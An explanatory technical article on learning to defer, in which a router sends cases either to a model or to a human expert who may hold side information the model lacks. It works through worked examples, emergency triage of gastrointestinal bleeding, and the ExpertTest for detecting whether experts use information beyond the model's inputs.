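# Deferring to experts who know things the model cannot see

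## How deferral works, and what an expert may know that the model does not

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system either makes the prediction for a case itself or passes the case to a human expert. Researchers have studied it on chest X-rays, hate speech and the risk that a defendant reoffends. The expert often knows something about the case that isn't in the system's data, for example because a doctor has examined the patient or a judge has heard the defendant speak. The rule that assigns cases uses only the system's data, so it can't take that knowledge into account.

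When a patient arrives in an emergency room with bleeding from the stomach or bowel, the physician must decide whether to admit them or send them home. A standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which turns nine facts into a number from 0 to 23: blood urea nitrogen, hemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or a history of fainting with this illness. US and international guidelines treat patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to discharge. But the score doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and adds that the patient's health record may not mention the drugs either, for instance if the patient has had little contact with doctors before. By asking about medicines, the physician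 can distinguish between two patients who have the same nine values, and therefore the same score, when only one of them takes blood thinners.

### The parts of a deferral system

A deferral system has a model, an expert and a router. The model makes a prediction from the recorded inputs. The expert is usually a person, whom the designers can consult but cannot retrain. The router takes the same recorded inputs as the model and assigns each case to either the model or the expert. To train the system, the designers need past cases that each include the inputs, the true outcome and the expert's answer. They need the expert's answers to estimate where the expert does well.

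*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" to distinguish the approach from rejection learning, which dates back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In rejection learning, a model abstains when its confidence is low and incurs a fixed penalty each time. The penalty doesn't depend on who handles the rejected case or how well they do. The paper gives the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them, however low its confidence.

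The training objective makes the difference exact. Write X for the recorded inputs, Y for the true outcome and H for the expert's answer. Let f(X) be the model's prediction, let r(X) be 1 if the router defers and 0 if it does not, and let ℓ be a loss, meaning a number that grows with the error. Training looks for the f and r that minimize the expected value

E[ (1 − r(X)) · ℓ(Y, f(X)) + r(X) · ℓ(Y, H) ].

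Only one of the two terms counts for each case, depending on whether the model or the expert handled it. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expression is the error rate of the combined system. Replacing ℓ(Y, H) with a constant gives the objective of rejection learning, which Madras and colleagues prove is the special case where the expert has the same loss on every example.

Error counts are hard to minimize directly because they jump from 0 to 1, which gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, avoided this problem by treating "defer" as one more label. If a task has K possible outcomes, their network produces K + 1 scores, and the case goes to the expert when the "defer" score is the highest. During training, every example raises the score of its true label, and if the expert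 got that example right, it also raises the "defer" score. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this procedure arrives at the best classifier and router among all those that use X alone. It requires a record of whether the expert was right on each past case, but not of the expert's reasons.

### Who has access to what

U stands for side information, which is anything relevant to the outcome that the expert can observe and that is not in X. The bleeding case includes an example of each quantity.

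| Quantity | In the bleeding case | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Features (X) | The nine inputs to the score | Model, router and expert |
| Side information (U) | The patient takes blood thinners | Expert only |
| Outcome (Y) | Whether the patient turns out to need hospital care | Nobody at the time; the designers later, for training |
| Expert's answer (H) | Admit or discharge | The system, once it has deferred; the designers, for training |

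In a diagram of this arrangement, arrows would run from X to the model, the router and the expert, and from U to the expert but not to the model or the router. Arrows would also run from X and U to Y, because both help determine the outcome. Another arrow would run from the expert to H, which could therefore contain information about both X and U.

What counts as side information U depends on the model's stated inputs X. A patient's use of blood thinners is side information for a score with these nine inputs, but it would become an ordinary feature if the hospital added a tenth input for medication and filled it in reliably.

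### What the methods assume about the expert

The founding papers on learning to defer allow for an expert who knows more than X. Madras and colleagues include auxiliary data that only the human decision-maker can use, and they write the expert's prediction as a function of both the features and these data. Mozannar and Sontag likewise let the expert work from a domain that may hold more information than X. They give privacy as one reason a model might lack this information, and they say the hard task is deciding when to defer without access to it.

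In both papers the router r is restricted to being a function of X, so it sends all patients with the same nine values to the same place. It can learn from past data how often the physician is right about patients with similar recorded values. That figure is an average over patients who take blood thinners and those who do not, and over those the physician questioned closely and those seen in a hurry. In practice, then, the methods treat the expert's accuracy as varying with X and average over any effect of U. The optimal rule under this restriction compares that average with the model's chance of being right.

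Madras and colleagues also included side information in their experiments. Data on real decision-makers were hard to obtain, so they trained a second classifier to stand in for the expert and gave it one extra input. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the extra input was whether the defendant later reoffended violently. The simulated expert made errors on 24% of cases and the baseline model on 29%. On Heritage Health, a set of patient records used to predict how many serious conditions a patient has, the extra input was the patient's main diagnosis group, and the error rates were 16% for the expert and 21% for the model. The COMPAS input gives away part of the answer, because anyone who reoffended violently has by definition reoffended, and no judge could know it in advance. The health version is more realistic, since a doctor may well know a diagnosis that a model's designers had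 to leave out.

In another experiment, the simulated expert kept the extra input, but the researchers flipped its answers with 30% probability for defendants below the average age. This made the expert less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still beat both the expert and the model working alone, because they sent more of the older defendants to the expert and fewer of the younger ones. They could do this because age was one of the features. If the expert's errors had depended on something unrelated to X, the router could not have predicted which cases the expert was likely to get wrong.

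More recent work questions a different assumption, that the expert's information is fixed. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the policy chooses both an expert and a source of advice for that expert to consult, though it makes both choices from the original input, before anyone has read the advice. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) contains an example in which handing over the case is the wrong choice. There are four possible labels. One feature, which might be some function of the patient's vital signs, narrows them to two, so a model with that feature alone is right half the time. A second feature, which might be a medical history that only the doctor can collect, settles which of the two labels is correct. Ordinary deferral returns only the doctor's answer, without combining the history with the model's reading of the vital signs, although in this example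 the combination would be right every time.

### Why an expert may do better than the model

An expert can beat a model on a case without having any side information, so an expert's advantage does not by itself show that the expert has such information.

Sometimes nobody ever recorded the information, as with the patient on blood thinners who has rarely seen a doctor. Much of what a physician notices during an examination also goes unrecorded. More work on the existing database will not recover this information.

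Sometimes the information is on record but the designers left it out of X, perhaps to protect privacy or to keep the score simple enough for a busy physician to add up by hand. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score also loses information from the inputs it does use. It sorts blood pressure into four bands, worth 0 to 3 points, and reduces pulse to a yes-or-no value. A physician who reads the actual pulse off the monitor therefore has side information relative to the score, even though pulse is one of its nine inputs.

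Sometimes the expert makes better use of the same X. A radiologist and a model may look at the same image, and the radiologist may recognize a pattern that the model did not learn in training. This is skill, not side information. A physician's general knowledge of how bleeding develops is not side information either, because it is not a fact about the particular patient.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, make much the same distinction. They compare the expert with a model class, F, the set of predictors that one could feasibly build from X. An expert who adds something beyond F may have information that X lacks, follow a decision rule that F does not contain, or both. For improving predictions, it does not matter to them which is true. It should matter to a hospital deciding how to spend its money, because the remedies differ.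 If the missing fact is already in the health record, the hospital can add it to the inputs. If the physician is reading the same inputs more skillfully, a better model might match the physician. If nobody wrote the fact down, the hospital has to keep asking the physician or start collecting it.

Testing for statistical dependence can help separate these explanations, whereas comparing accuracy cannot, because the expert is more accurate in all of them. If a physician uses only X, however skillfully, plus some random inconsistency, then H adds no information about Y once X is known. This condition is called conditional independence, and it normally fails when the physician uses side information. Alur and colleagues built a test on this fact in their 2023 paper and found evidence that emergency physicians use information beyond the score's nine inputs.

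### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were arguing about expert advantage long before anyone trained a router. They contrasted clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. In an early comparison, by Sarbin in 1943, the experts had side information that the formula lacked. College counselors predicted the grades of incoming students, and so did an equation with two variables, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both of these, along with an interviewer's notes, personality and interest inventories, further test scores and an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and they then interviewed the student themselves. The two methods did about equally well for women, but the equation did better for men, by 8% in predicted variance.

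There were about 20 such studies when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. The book argued for formulas, but it also gave the best-known example for the other side. Suppose a formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The broken leg is what we called U above. The formula has no term for it, because broken legs are too rare to have figured in the data behind the formula, so any sensible person would overrule the prediction.

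In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl returned to the broken-leg example and accepted that a broken leg should override the formula. But they argued that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions, so that the wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overruling more sparingly, but considered this untested.

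*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) has the broadest count from that period, covering 136 studies of health and human behavior. It counted one method as better only if the gap was of practical size, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula was better in 64 studies, the clinician was better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In a majority of the studies the clinician had all the formula's information and more, and in none was the reverse true. Grove and Meehl looked for something the 8 exceptions had in common, found nothing, and attributed them to a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra information.

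This is strong evidence that extra information does not automatically produce better predictions. It is less informative about deferral, because each study compares the clinician and the formula over a whole group of cases. Even when the two tie overall, the clinician may have been right in some cases where the formula was wrong, and a deferral system needs only to find those cases.

An expert can predict much less accurately than an algorithm on average and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the outcome is Y = X + U + noise. The algorithm has only X, and its best prediction is X itself. The expert has both X and U but registers only whether each is positive or negative, so the expert's prediction is H = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise. Suppose X and U are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard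 deviations of 3 and 1. Leaving the noise terms aside, the algorithm's mean squared error is then 1 and the expert's is about 5.6. Nearly all of the expert's error comes from reducing X to its sign, and the algorithm already makes full use of X. A hospital that compared only the two averages would drop the expert and lose its only source of information about U.

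## What a router can achieve without seeing the side information

A router that sees only X can still benefit from the expert's side information, because the expert's average accuracy at each value of X includes the answers the expert got right by using that information.

### The best rule from X alone

Take a single value x of the features, and suppose that every wrong answer costs 1 and every right answer costs 0. If the model handles the cases at x, it does best by predicting their most common outcome, and its chance of being right is then the largest of the probabilities P(Y = y | X = x). If the expert handles them, the chance of a right answer is P(H = Y | X = x). The router should therefore defer when

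P(H = Y | X = x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | X = x).

Mozannar and Sontag prove that this rule gives the combined system its lowest possible error rate. The proof is short because the total error rate is an average over x, and the router can choose separately at each value. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a router that deferred half the cases at x by coin toss would have an accuracy midway between the expert's and the model's, which cannot be higher than the better of the two.

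Side information affects only the left-hand side of the rule. If U takes a limited number of values, the expert's accuracy at x is

P(H = Y | X = x) = Σ_u P(U = u | X = x) · P(H = Y | X = x, U = u).

Each term is the expert's accuracy when the hidden fact is u, weighted by how common u is among the cases at x. The router needs only the total. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the expert's additional knowledge makes it possible to beat even the best classifier that uses X.

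To see what the router loses, write a(u) for the model's accuracy at x when the hidden fact is u, and b(u) for the expert's. A router that also saw U could pick the better of the two for each u. A router without U has to pick one of them for all the cases at x. If it defers, the accuracy it gives up is

E[ max(a(U) − b(U), 0) | X = x ],

which is the model's lead over the expert, counted only where the model is ahead. If it keeps the cases, a and b change places. The loss is zero when the same party is at least as good for every value of U, so hidden information costs the router something only when it changes who should handle the case.

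### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. At one value of x, 30% of cases carry a sign that only the expert can see, perhaps a patient's pallor that nobody writes down. There are three possible outcomes, and the model always predicts outcome 1, the most common at x.

| Cases at x | Share of cases | Model is right | Expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 30% | 25% | 95% |
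| Without the sign | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 70.5% |

The rule compares the two figures in the bottom row. Since the expert's 70.5% is higher than the model's 60%, it defers every case at x, and the system is right 70.5% of the time. A router that also had the sign as an input would defer only the cases with the sign and be right 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 75% = 81% of the time. The 10.5-point gap comes entirely from the cases without the sign, which the rule defers even though the expert is 15 points less accurate on them than the model.

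More past cases at x would not close this gap, because they would make the estimate of 70.5% more precise without showing which patients were pale. A new feature correlated with the sign would help. If pallor is more common in older patients and the hospital adds age to X, the router can treat older and younger patients differently. With the other figures in the table unchanged, deferral is the better choice in groups where more than about 18% of cases carry the sign. In groups below that level, the router sends every case to the model, including the few patients with the sign, for whom the model is right only a quarter of the time. The hospital could also ask the expert about the sign and give the answer to the model, which is the alternative in *To Ask or Not to Ask*.

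### How training estimates the average

The method of Mozannar and Sontag, which treats "defer" as an extra label, estimates both sides of the rule from past cases. The network's K + 1 scores first become positive shares that sum to 1. Call them p_y(x) for each label y and p_defer(x) for deferral. For a past case with outcome y and expert's answer h, the training loss is

−log p_y(x) − 1[h = y] · log p_defer(x),

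where 1[h = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Now average this loss over all the past cases at x. The term for label y gets the weight P(Y = y | X = x), and the term for deferral gets the weight P(H = Y | X = x). A sum of this form is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The label weights add up to 1, so the best shares are

p_y(x) = P(Y = y | X = x) / (1 + P(H = Y | X = x)),

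p_defer(x) = P(H = Y | X = x) / (1 + P(H = Y | X = x)).

Both have the same denominator, so deferring when p_defer is the largest share is the same as following the rule. In the constructed example, deferral gets 0.705/1.705, or about 0.41, and outcome 1 gets 0.6/1.705, or about 0.35. The calculation does not use U, which influenced the training data only by making the expert right more often. This assumes that the expert's past decisions did not change the outcomes or determine which outcomes were recorded.

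The second formula also gives the expert's accuracy, as p_defer/(1 − p_defer). Verma and Nalisnick found that this estimate is unreliable in practice. The network can output a p_defer above one half, which makes the estimated probability greater than 1. They tested the estimate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. The router may still send those images to the right place, but a hospital could not use the estimate to judge how far to trust the expert.

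They fix this by training a separate yes-or-no output for each label and another for whether the expert is right, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. The average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy fell to 3.01%, from 7.58% for the original method with estimates above 1 reduced to 1. Better calibration does not recover the side information, though. In the constructed example, an estimate of 70.5% is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong both for patients with the sign and for those without it.

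Side information makes a related problem much harder to learn. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) study a machine that advises a human, who combines the advice with private information and then acts. The machine chooses among N policies and learns from the rewards over T rounds. Even if the human follows a fixed rule, the reward the machine loses by not using the best policy from the start grows at least in proportion to √(TN) in the worst case. Trying one policy reveals little about the others because the machine can't work out what the human would have done with different advice.

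Deferring to a human whose behavior stays the same avoids this difficulty. With K possible actions and N candidate policies, Bordt and von Luxburg bound the missed reward over T rounds by √(8T(K + 1) ln N). Going from a thousand candidate policies to a million multiplies this bound by only about 1.4, whereas a bound proportional to √N would grow by a factor of about 32. In this setting, a designer can therefore search a large set of routers without observing U.

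### Why the model's confidence is not enough

Rejection learning, which ignores the expert's track record, goes wrong when the model is confident and the expert knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of the patients at some x take a drug that their records omit. The model is right about 20% of these patients and 98% of the others, or 90.2% overall. The physician asks about medicines and is right about 95% of the patients taking the drug and 96% of the others, or 95.9% overall. A router that defers when the model's confidence is below 80% leaves all these patients to the model, although the physician would do better. This can happen even when the model's confidence is accurate, because the router doesn't compare it with the physician's accuracy.

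Comparing the two averages works in this case, but not when the decisive fact is rare. If only 1% of the patients take the drug, the model is right 97.2% of the time and the physician 96.0%, so the best rule based on X leaves every patient to the model, including those for whom it is usually wrong. Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg has the same problem. The formula is so reliable on ordinary evenings that a router would not defer even to someone who had seen the plaster cast.

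Madras and colleagues also compared deferral with rejection learning on COMPAS and Heritage Health. When the simulated expert with the extra input was more accurate than the model, deferral gave a better tradeoff between accuracy and fairness than rejection. Fairness meant similar rates of false positives and false negatives across racial groups in COMPAS and age groups in Heritage Health. Most of the gain was in fairness, since the expert was already accurate on the deferred cases.

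The gain in accuracy was clearer in the experiment with flipped answers, where deferral was more accurate than rejection whatever share of cases was passed on. Roughly the first 40% of cases passed on under deferral improved the system's accuracy, while under rejection the first 10% helped hardly more than the last 10%. Madras and colleagues had to drop their simplest router for this test because it passed on any case whose score fell between two thresholds. It would have sent two defendants of different ages with the same score to the same place, even if the expert was much more reliable on one than the other.

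These results support modeling the expert's accuracy. They don't measure how much a router would gain from the hidden attribute, because neither method had access to it.

Mozannar and Sontag tested routing by confidence more directly on CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset. Their simulated expert was always right when the X-ray contained support devices and right 70% of the time otherwise. They reasoned that a patient with such devices may have a medical history that the expert knows. Routing by the model's confidence alone did worst. Training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the expert is right, then comparing the two, did better. Training the classifier and router together did best. When the expert was 70% accurate on every image, the separate model of the expert no longer improved on confidence alone, as one would expect if its advantage came from knowing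 where the expert was strong. However, the devices are visible in the image, so X contained a good clue to where the expert's knowledge would help, and there might be no such clue for something like unrecorded pallor.

Radiologists can read the CheXpert labels off the images, so a good enough model of the full image would not need an expert. Mozannar and Sontag therefore ran another version of the experiment with the left part of every X-ray hidden from the model during both training and testing. All three methods got worse, but the gaps between them remained.

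Estimating the two accuracies separately is sound in principle, but it is inefficient when data or model capacity is limited, because it trains the classifier to fit every case, including those that only the expert can get right. Joint training focuses the classifier on the cases it will keep. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right 70.12% of the time and the separately trained one 62.33%.

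### When the expert loses access to the side information

P(H = Y | X = x) depends on the conditions the expert works under, and the router cannot detect when those conditions change. Suppose the hospital in the constructed example trained its router on the answers of physicians who examined their patients, but now sends deferred cases to a remote physician who reads only the record. Accuracy drops from 95% to 30% on cases with the sign and stays at 60% on the others, so the system is right in 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 51% of cases. The router still defers every case because its estimate of the physician's accuracy is still 70.5%. The hospital would do better to let the model answer alone, with 60% accuracy.

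The exact figure of 30% matters little. If an expert's answer depends only on x and chance, then

P(H = Y | X = x) = Σ_y P(H = y | X = x) · P(Y = y | X = x).

This is a weighted average of the outcome probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Someone who knows only x can do no better than the best prediction from x, which in this example is right 60% of the time. A skilled reader may still beat a real model that falls short of that best prediction, but no longer has the advantage that came from side information.

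In the opposite mismatch, the hospital collects its training answers from physicians who read only files, but the physicians who would handle deferred cases also examine patients. The router estimates the physicians' accuracy at 51% and keeps every case at x, although those who examine patients would be right 70.5% of the time. This error can last a long time, because the system learns whether the expert is right only from the cases it defers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the same problem for an expert who recovers after a period of poor performance, and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

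Designers therefore need to collect training answers from experts who have the same access to information as they will have in use. If physicians will see patients in person, their training answers should come from in-person visits, with the same freedom to ask questions and about the same time for each case. Answers from annotators who labeled files in an office estimate a different quantity. If access will vary, designers need a separate estimate for each kind of access. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* similarly estimates how often each expert errs with each source of advice that the system supplies.

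Most methods assume that expert behavior will not change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) explicitly excludes such changes from its analysis. Yet experts' behavior can change within a morning, even when they have the same information. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

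Mou and colleagues' router uses the position of a case in the working session and whether the expert's latest answers on deferred cases were right. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators over a session. For the annotator with the largest gain, the system was right 93.70% of the time, compared with 90.38% for a router that ignored time. They then lowered the expert's accuracy by a further 15 percentage points for five cases in a row, without retraining. During the drop, the gain shrank from 3.33 to 2.43 points because the router relied partly on the expert's usual accuracy and deferred too often. Feedback on recent answers reduced the loss by only 0.58 points. The expert's accuracy in these simulations depended on time alone, so they do not test the loss of side information.

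The hospital in the constructed example could still detect its mistake by comparing the remote physician's decisions on deferred cases with the outcomes. If it expects 70.5% of the decisions to be right and the true rate has fallen to 51%, 100 deferred cases at x are enough to show the difference, since chance alone would typically move the result by less than 5 points. The check works only if the outcomes become known soon enough, and by then the physician has already decided those 100 cases.

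## Testing whether experts use information the model lacks

A hospital considering replacing its physicians' triage decisions with a score would first want to know whether those decisions reflect any information missing from its data. Its records hold the features, decision and outcome for every past patient, but not U. Alur and colleagues showed in 2023 that such records can still reveal whether physicians use side information.

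### Why comparing accuracy does not settle it

Alur and colleagues simulated the earlier example, in which Y = X + U + noise, the algorithm predicts X, and the expert answers H = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise. They spread X evenly between −2 and 2 and U evenly between −1 and 1, and used standard normal noise in both equations. The algorithm's mean squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Some of that gap could be due to scale, since a forecaster who always answers one hundredth of the true value has a large error but perfect information. The researchers therefore rescaled the expert's answers using the straight line that best fit the outcomes. This reduced the expert's error to 1.92, still well above the algorithm's.

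Suppose that another expert ignores U and answers sign(X) + noise. This uninformed expert also has a mean squared error of 2.67, because with these distributions sign(U) misses U by as much, on average, as leaving U out. Only the informed expert is worth keeping, even though both have the same error. If we subtract sign(X) from each expert's answer, the informed expert's remainder is a noisy reading of sign(U), while the uninformed expert's is only noise. An algorithm that adds a quarter of the informed expert's remainder to its own prediction lowers its error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

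Conditional independence separates the two. The null hypothesis is that Y is independent of H given X, or

P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X).

The hypothesis fails only when U affects both the outcome and the decision. It still holds if a physician hears about a symptom unrelated to the bleeding, or overlooks one that is related. Rejecting the hypothesis means H contains information about Y that no algorithm could extract from X, so the hospital does not have to choose an algorithm for comparison.

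### ExpertTest step by step

Alur and colleagues call their test ExpertTest. Suppose two patients have the same X, and the physician admitted one and sent the other home. If the physician used only X and chance, each patient was equally likely to be the one admitted, so swapping the two decisions gives an equally likely record. If the physician used side information well, swapping them will usually make the decisions worse. The test has five steps.

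1. Choose a measure of distance between cases and a number of pairs, L. Pair the two most similar cases, then the two most similar of those left, and so on until there are L pairs.
2. Compute the loss of the expert's real answers on these cases, for example the number of errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two expert answers and leave the features and outcomes where they are. Compute the loss of the resulting synthetic dataset.
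4. Repeat step 3 until there are K synthetic datasets.
5. Let τ be the share of synthetic datasets with a lower loss than the real one, settling ties by coin toss. Reject the null hypothesis if τ is small, say at most 0.05.

If the null hypothesis is true and the cases in each pair are identical, the real loss is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 losses. So τ is a p-value, apart from an error of at most 1/(K + 1). It estimates how often an expert without side information would have done as well as this one.

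Here is an invented example with six pairs. The two patients in each pair have identical features.

| Pair | Needed hospital care? | Physician's decisions | Errors as recorded | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, no | Admit, discharge | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Yes, no | Admit, discharge | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Yes, no | Admit, discharge | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Yes, no | Discharge, admit | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes, no | Admit, admit | 1 | 1 |
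| 6 | No, no | Admit, discharge | 1 | 1 |

The physician made four errors. Swaps change nothing in pairs 5 and 6, so the synthetic datasets differ only in pairs 1 to 4, each of which has an even chance of contributing no errors or two. The synthetic loss is lower than the real loss when none of those four pairs contributes errors, which happens 1 time in 16. The two losses are equal when exactly one pair does, which happens 4 times in 16. Counting half the ties, τ is about 3/16, or 0.19, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis. If the physician had got pair 4 the right way round, no swap could have lowered the loss, and τ would have been about 0.03.

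With yes-or-no answers, the test depends only on pairs that differ in both outcome and decision. Swapping the decisions in such a pair either creates one false positive and one false negative or removes one of each. Alur and colleagues point out that the result therefore doesn't depend on how much worse a hospital considers one kind of error than the other.

### How similar the pairs must be

Few datasets contain many identical cases, so the test usually has to pair cases that are merely close. If the physician admits 80% of patients like one member of a pair and 79% of patients like the other, the two ways of assigning an admission and a discharge are no longer equally likely, even without side information. Let ε be the largest gap, over all the pairs, between the true probability of a swapped assignment and one half. Alur and colleagues prove that when the null hypothesis is true,

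P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + (1 − (1 − ε)^L) + 1/(K + 1),

where α is the chosen threshold. For identical pairs ε is 0 and the middle term disappears. For the physician with rates of 80% and 79%, ε is about 0.015, and with 100 such pairs the middle term is 0.79, which makes the guarantee useless.

The large-sample analysis assumes that the expert's behavior is smooth, meaning that the probability of any given answer at x is at most 1 + C·‖x − x′‖ times its probability at x′, where C is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two cases. This restricts only the expert's answers, and outcomes can vary with X in any way. Under this assumption, ε shrinks as the sample grows and closer pairs become available. The false-positive rate then approaches α, provided that L grows more slowly than n^(1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of features. This rate is slow. With nine continuous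 features, halving the typical distance between neighbors takes about 2⁹, or 512, times as many cases.

Newer theory is more encouraging. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study tests that shuffle answers within small groups of similar cases, and ExpertTest has this form with groups of two. For pairs, they bound the excess false-positive rate by

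4 · Σ (difference in the expert's answers) × (difference in outcomes),

where the sum runs over the pairs and each difference is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no variable is just the gap between the two probabilities. Because the two differences multiply, it is enough for one of them to be small. If the 100 pairs above also differ by one percentage point in the risk of a bad outcome, the bound is 4 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.04, against 0.79 from the older formula. Chen and colleagues also find that little is lost by using pairs instead of larger groups. In a linear model with weak dependence, a test on pairs needs about twice as many cases as the best possible test.

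Choosing L is still a trade-off, because more pairs give the test more power to detect side information, but the later pairs are less alike. In one simulation by Alur and colleagues, the expert ordered 70% of the pairs correctly and the features did not help predict the outcome. The test detected the side information about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40, and further pairs added little. In another simulation, with 500 cases, the outcome and the expert's answer were each the sum of three features plus separate noise, so the null hypothesis was true. False rejections rose steeply with L, and at L = 250, where every case had to be paired, the test rejected every time. This happens because the case with the larger feature values in a badly matched pair tends to have both the higher outcome and the higher answer, so swapping the answers raises the loss just as it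 would if the expert had side information.

With a moderate L, the test does well on the sign(X) + sign(U) example. Using 100 pairs out of 1,000 cases, it rejected the null hypothesis in 94% of simulated datasets. When the researchers matched the pairs on U as well as X, so that nothing remained hidden, it rejected the null in 3%.

### Emergency physicians and gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals in one US health system between 2014 and 2018. X was the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, in the coarse form the score uses. H was the emergency physician's decision to admit or discharge. Y was 1 if the patient needed an urgent procedure in the hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back within 30 days with further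 bleeding. A purely diagnostic endoscopy or colonoscopy did not count. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

The study compared the physicians with simple rules that admit every patient whose score is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits, and specificity is the share of those without one whom it sends home.

| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
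|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The widest gap in accuracy, 0.79 for the rule "admit above 7" against 0.55 for the physicians, is weak evidence about who understands the patients better. The rule achieves its accuracy by sending home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome, or about 410 people in this sample, whereas the physicians sent home about 15. No emergency department would accept that trade-off. The rule "admit above 2" is a fairer comparison, because it has nearly the physicians' sensitivity and would have admitted about 470 fewer patients. On these figures, using the score arguably leads to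 better decisions, and a hospital that considered nothing else might automate admissions.

The results of ExpertTest suggest the opposite. The researchers ran it with K = 1,000 and several values of L, up to 1,808 pairs, which include almost every patient.

| Pairs (L) | p-value | Swaps that raise the loss | Swaps that lower the loss | Pairs not identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 5 | 1 | None |
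| 250 | 0.003 | 12 | 1 | None |
| 500 | below 0.001 | 21 | 2 | None |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 | 42 | 2 | None |
| 1,808 | below 0.001 | 66 | 4 | 265 |

Only 23 of the first 500 pairs carry any information, mainly because the physicians admitted so many people that most pairs consist of two admissions. In 21 of those 23, the admitted patient was the one who had the adverse outcome. The p-values follow from these counts as in the six-pair example. At L = 100, a five-to-one split gives 4/64, or 0.0625, which is close to the 0.061 from random swaps. For L up to 1,000, the patients in each pair are identical on the nine inputs, so these results do not depend on the smoothness assumption.

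The physicians' advantage might still come from seeing the exact values that the score rounds into bands. The researchers repeated the test with exact values for the four continuous inputs. No two patients were identical any longer, but the first 1,000 pairs were very close. Swaps raised the loss in 36 of those pairs and lowered it in 6, so rounding explains little of the result.

The outcome definition is a bigger worry. ExpertTest assumes that the expert's answer does not affect the outcome, and here it might. Suppose a patient has a bleed that a specialist would treat but that would stop on its own. If the physician admits this patient, the record shows an urgent procedure and Y is 1. If the patient goes home and recovers, Y is 0. Physicians who admitted patients at random could then appear to have side information. Alur and colleagues reply that a gastrointestinal specialist, not the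 emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and that they can see which discharged patients came back. Both facts help, but neither accounts for bleeds that stop at home, and the data do not include patients who went to another health system. Nearly half of the admitted patients had a recorded adverse outcome, compared with only a few percent of those sent home. Physicians' judgment probably accounts for much of that difference, but the study cannot show how much. The problem is more serious when the expert's answer is meant to change the outcome, as in the college advising that *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines with an adapted version of the test.

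### How far a rejection reaches

The rejection shows only that physicians use information beyond the nine inputs in the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. A hospital's records contain much more, including the patient's age, which is not part of the score. If the physicians' advantage came from age and the medication list, a model with those two extra inputs could match it. To find out whether physicians know things that are nowhere in the record, the hospital would have to run the test with the whole record as X, but it would then have too few similar patients to compare.

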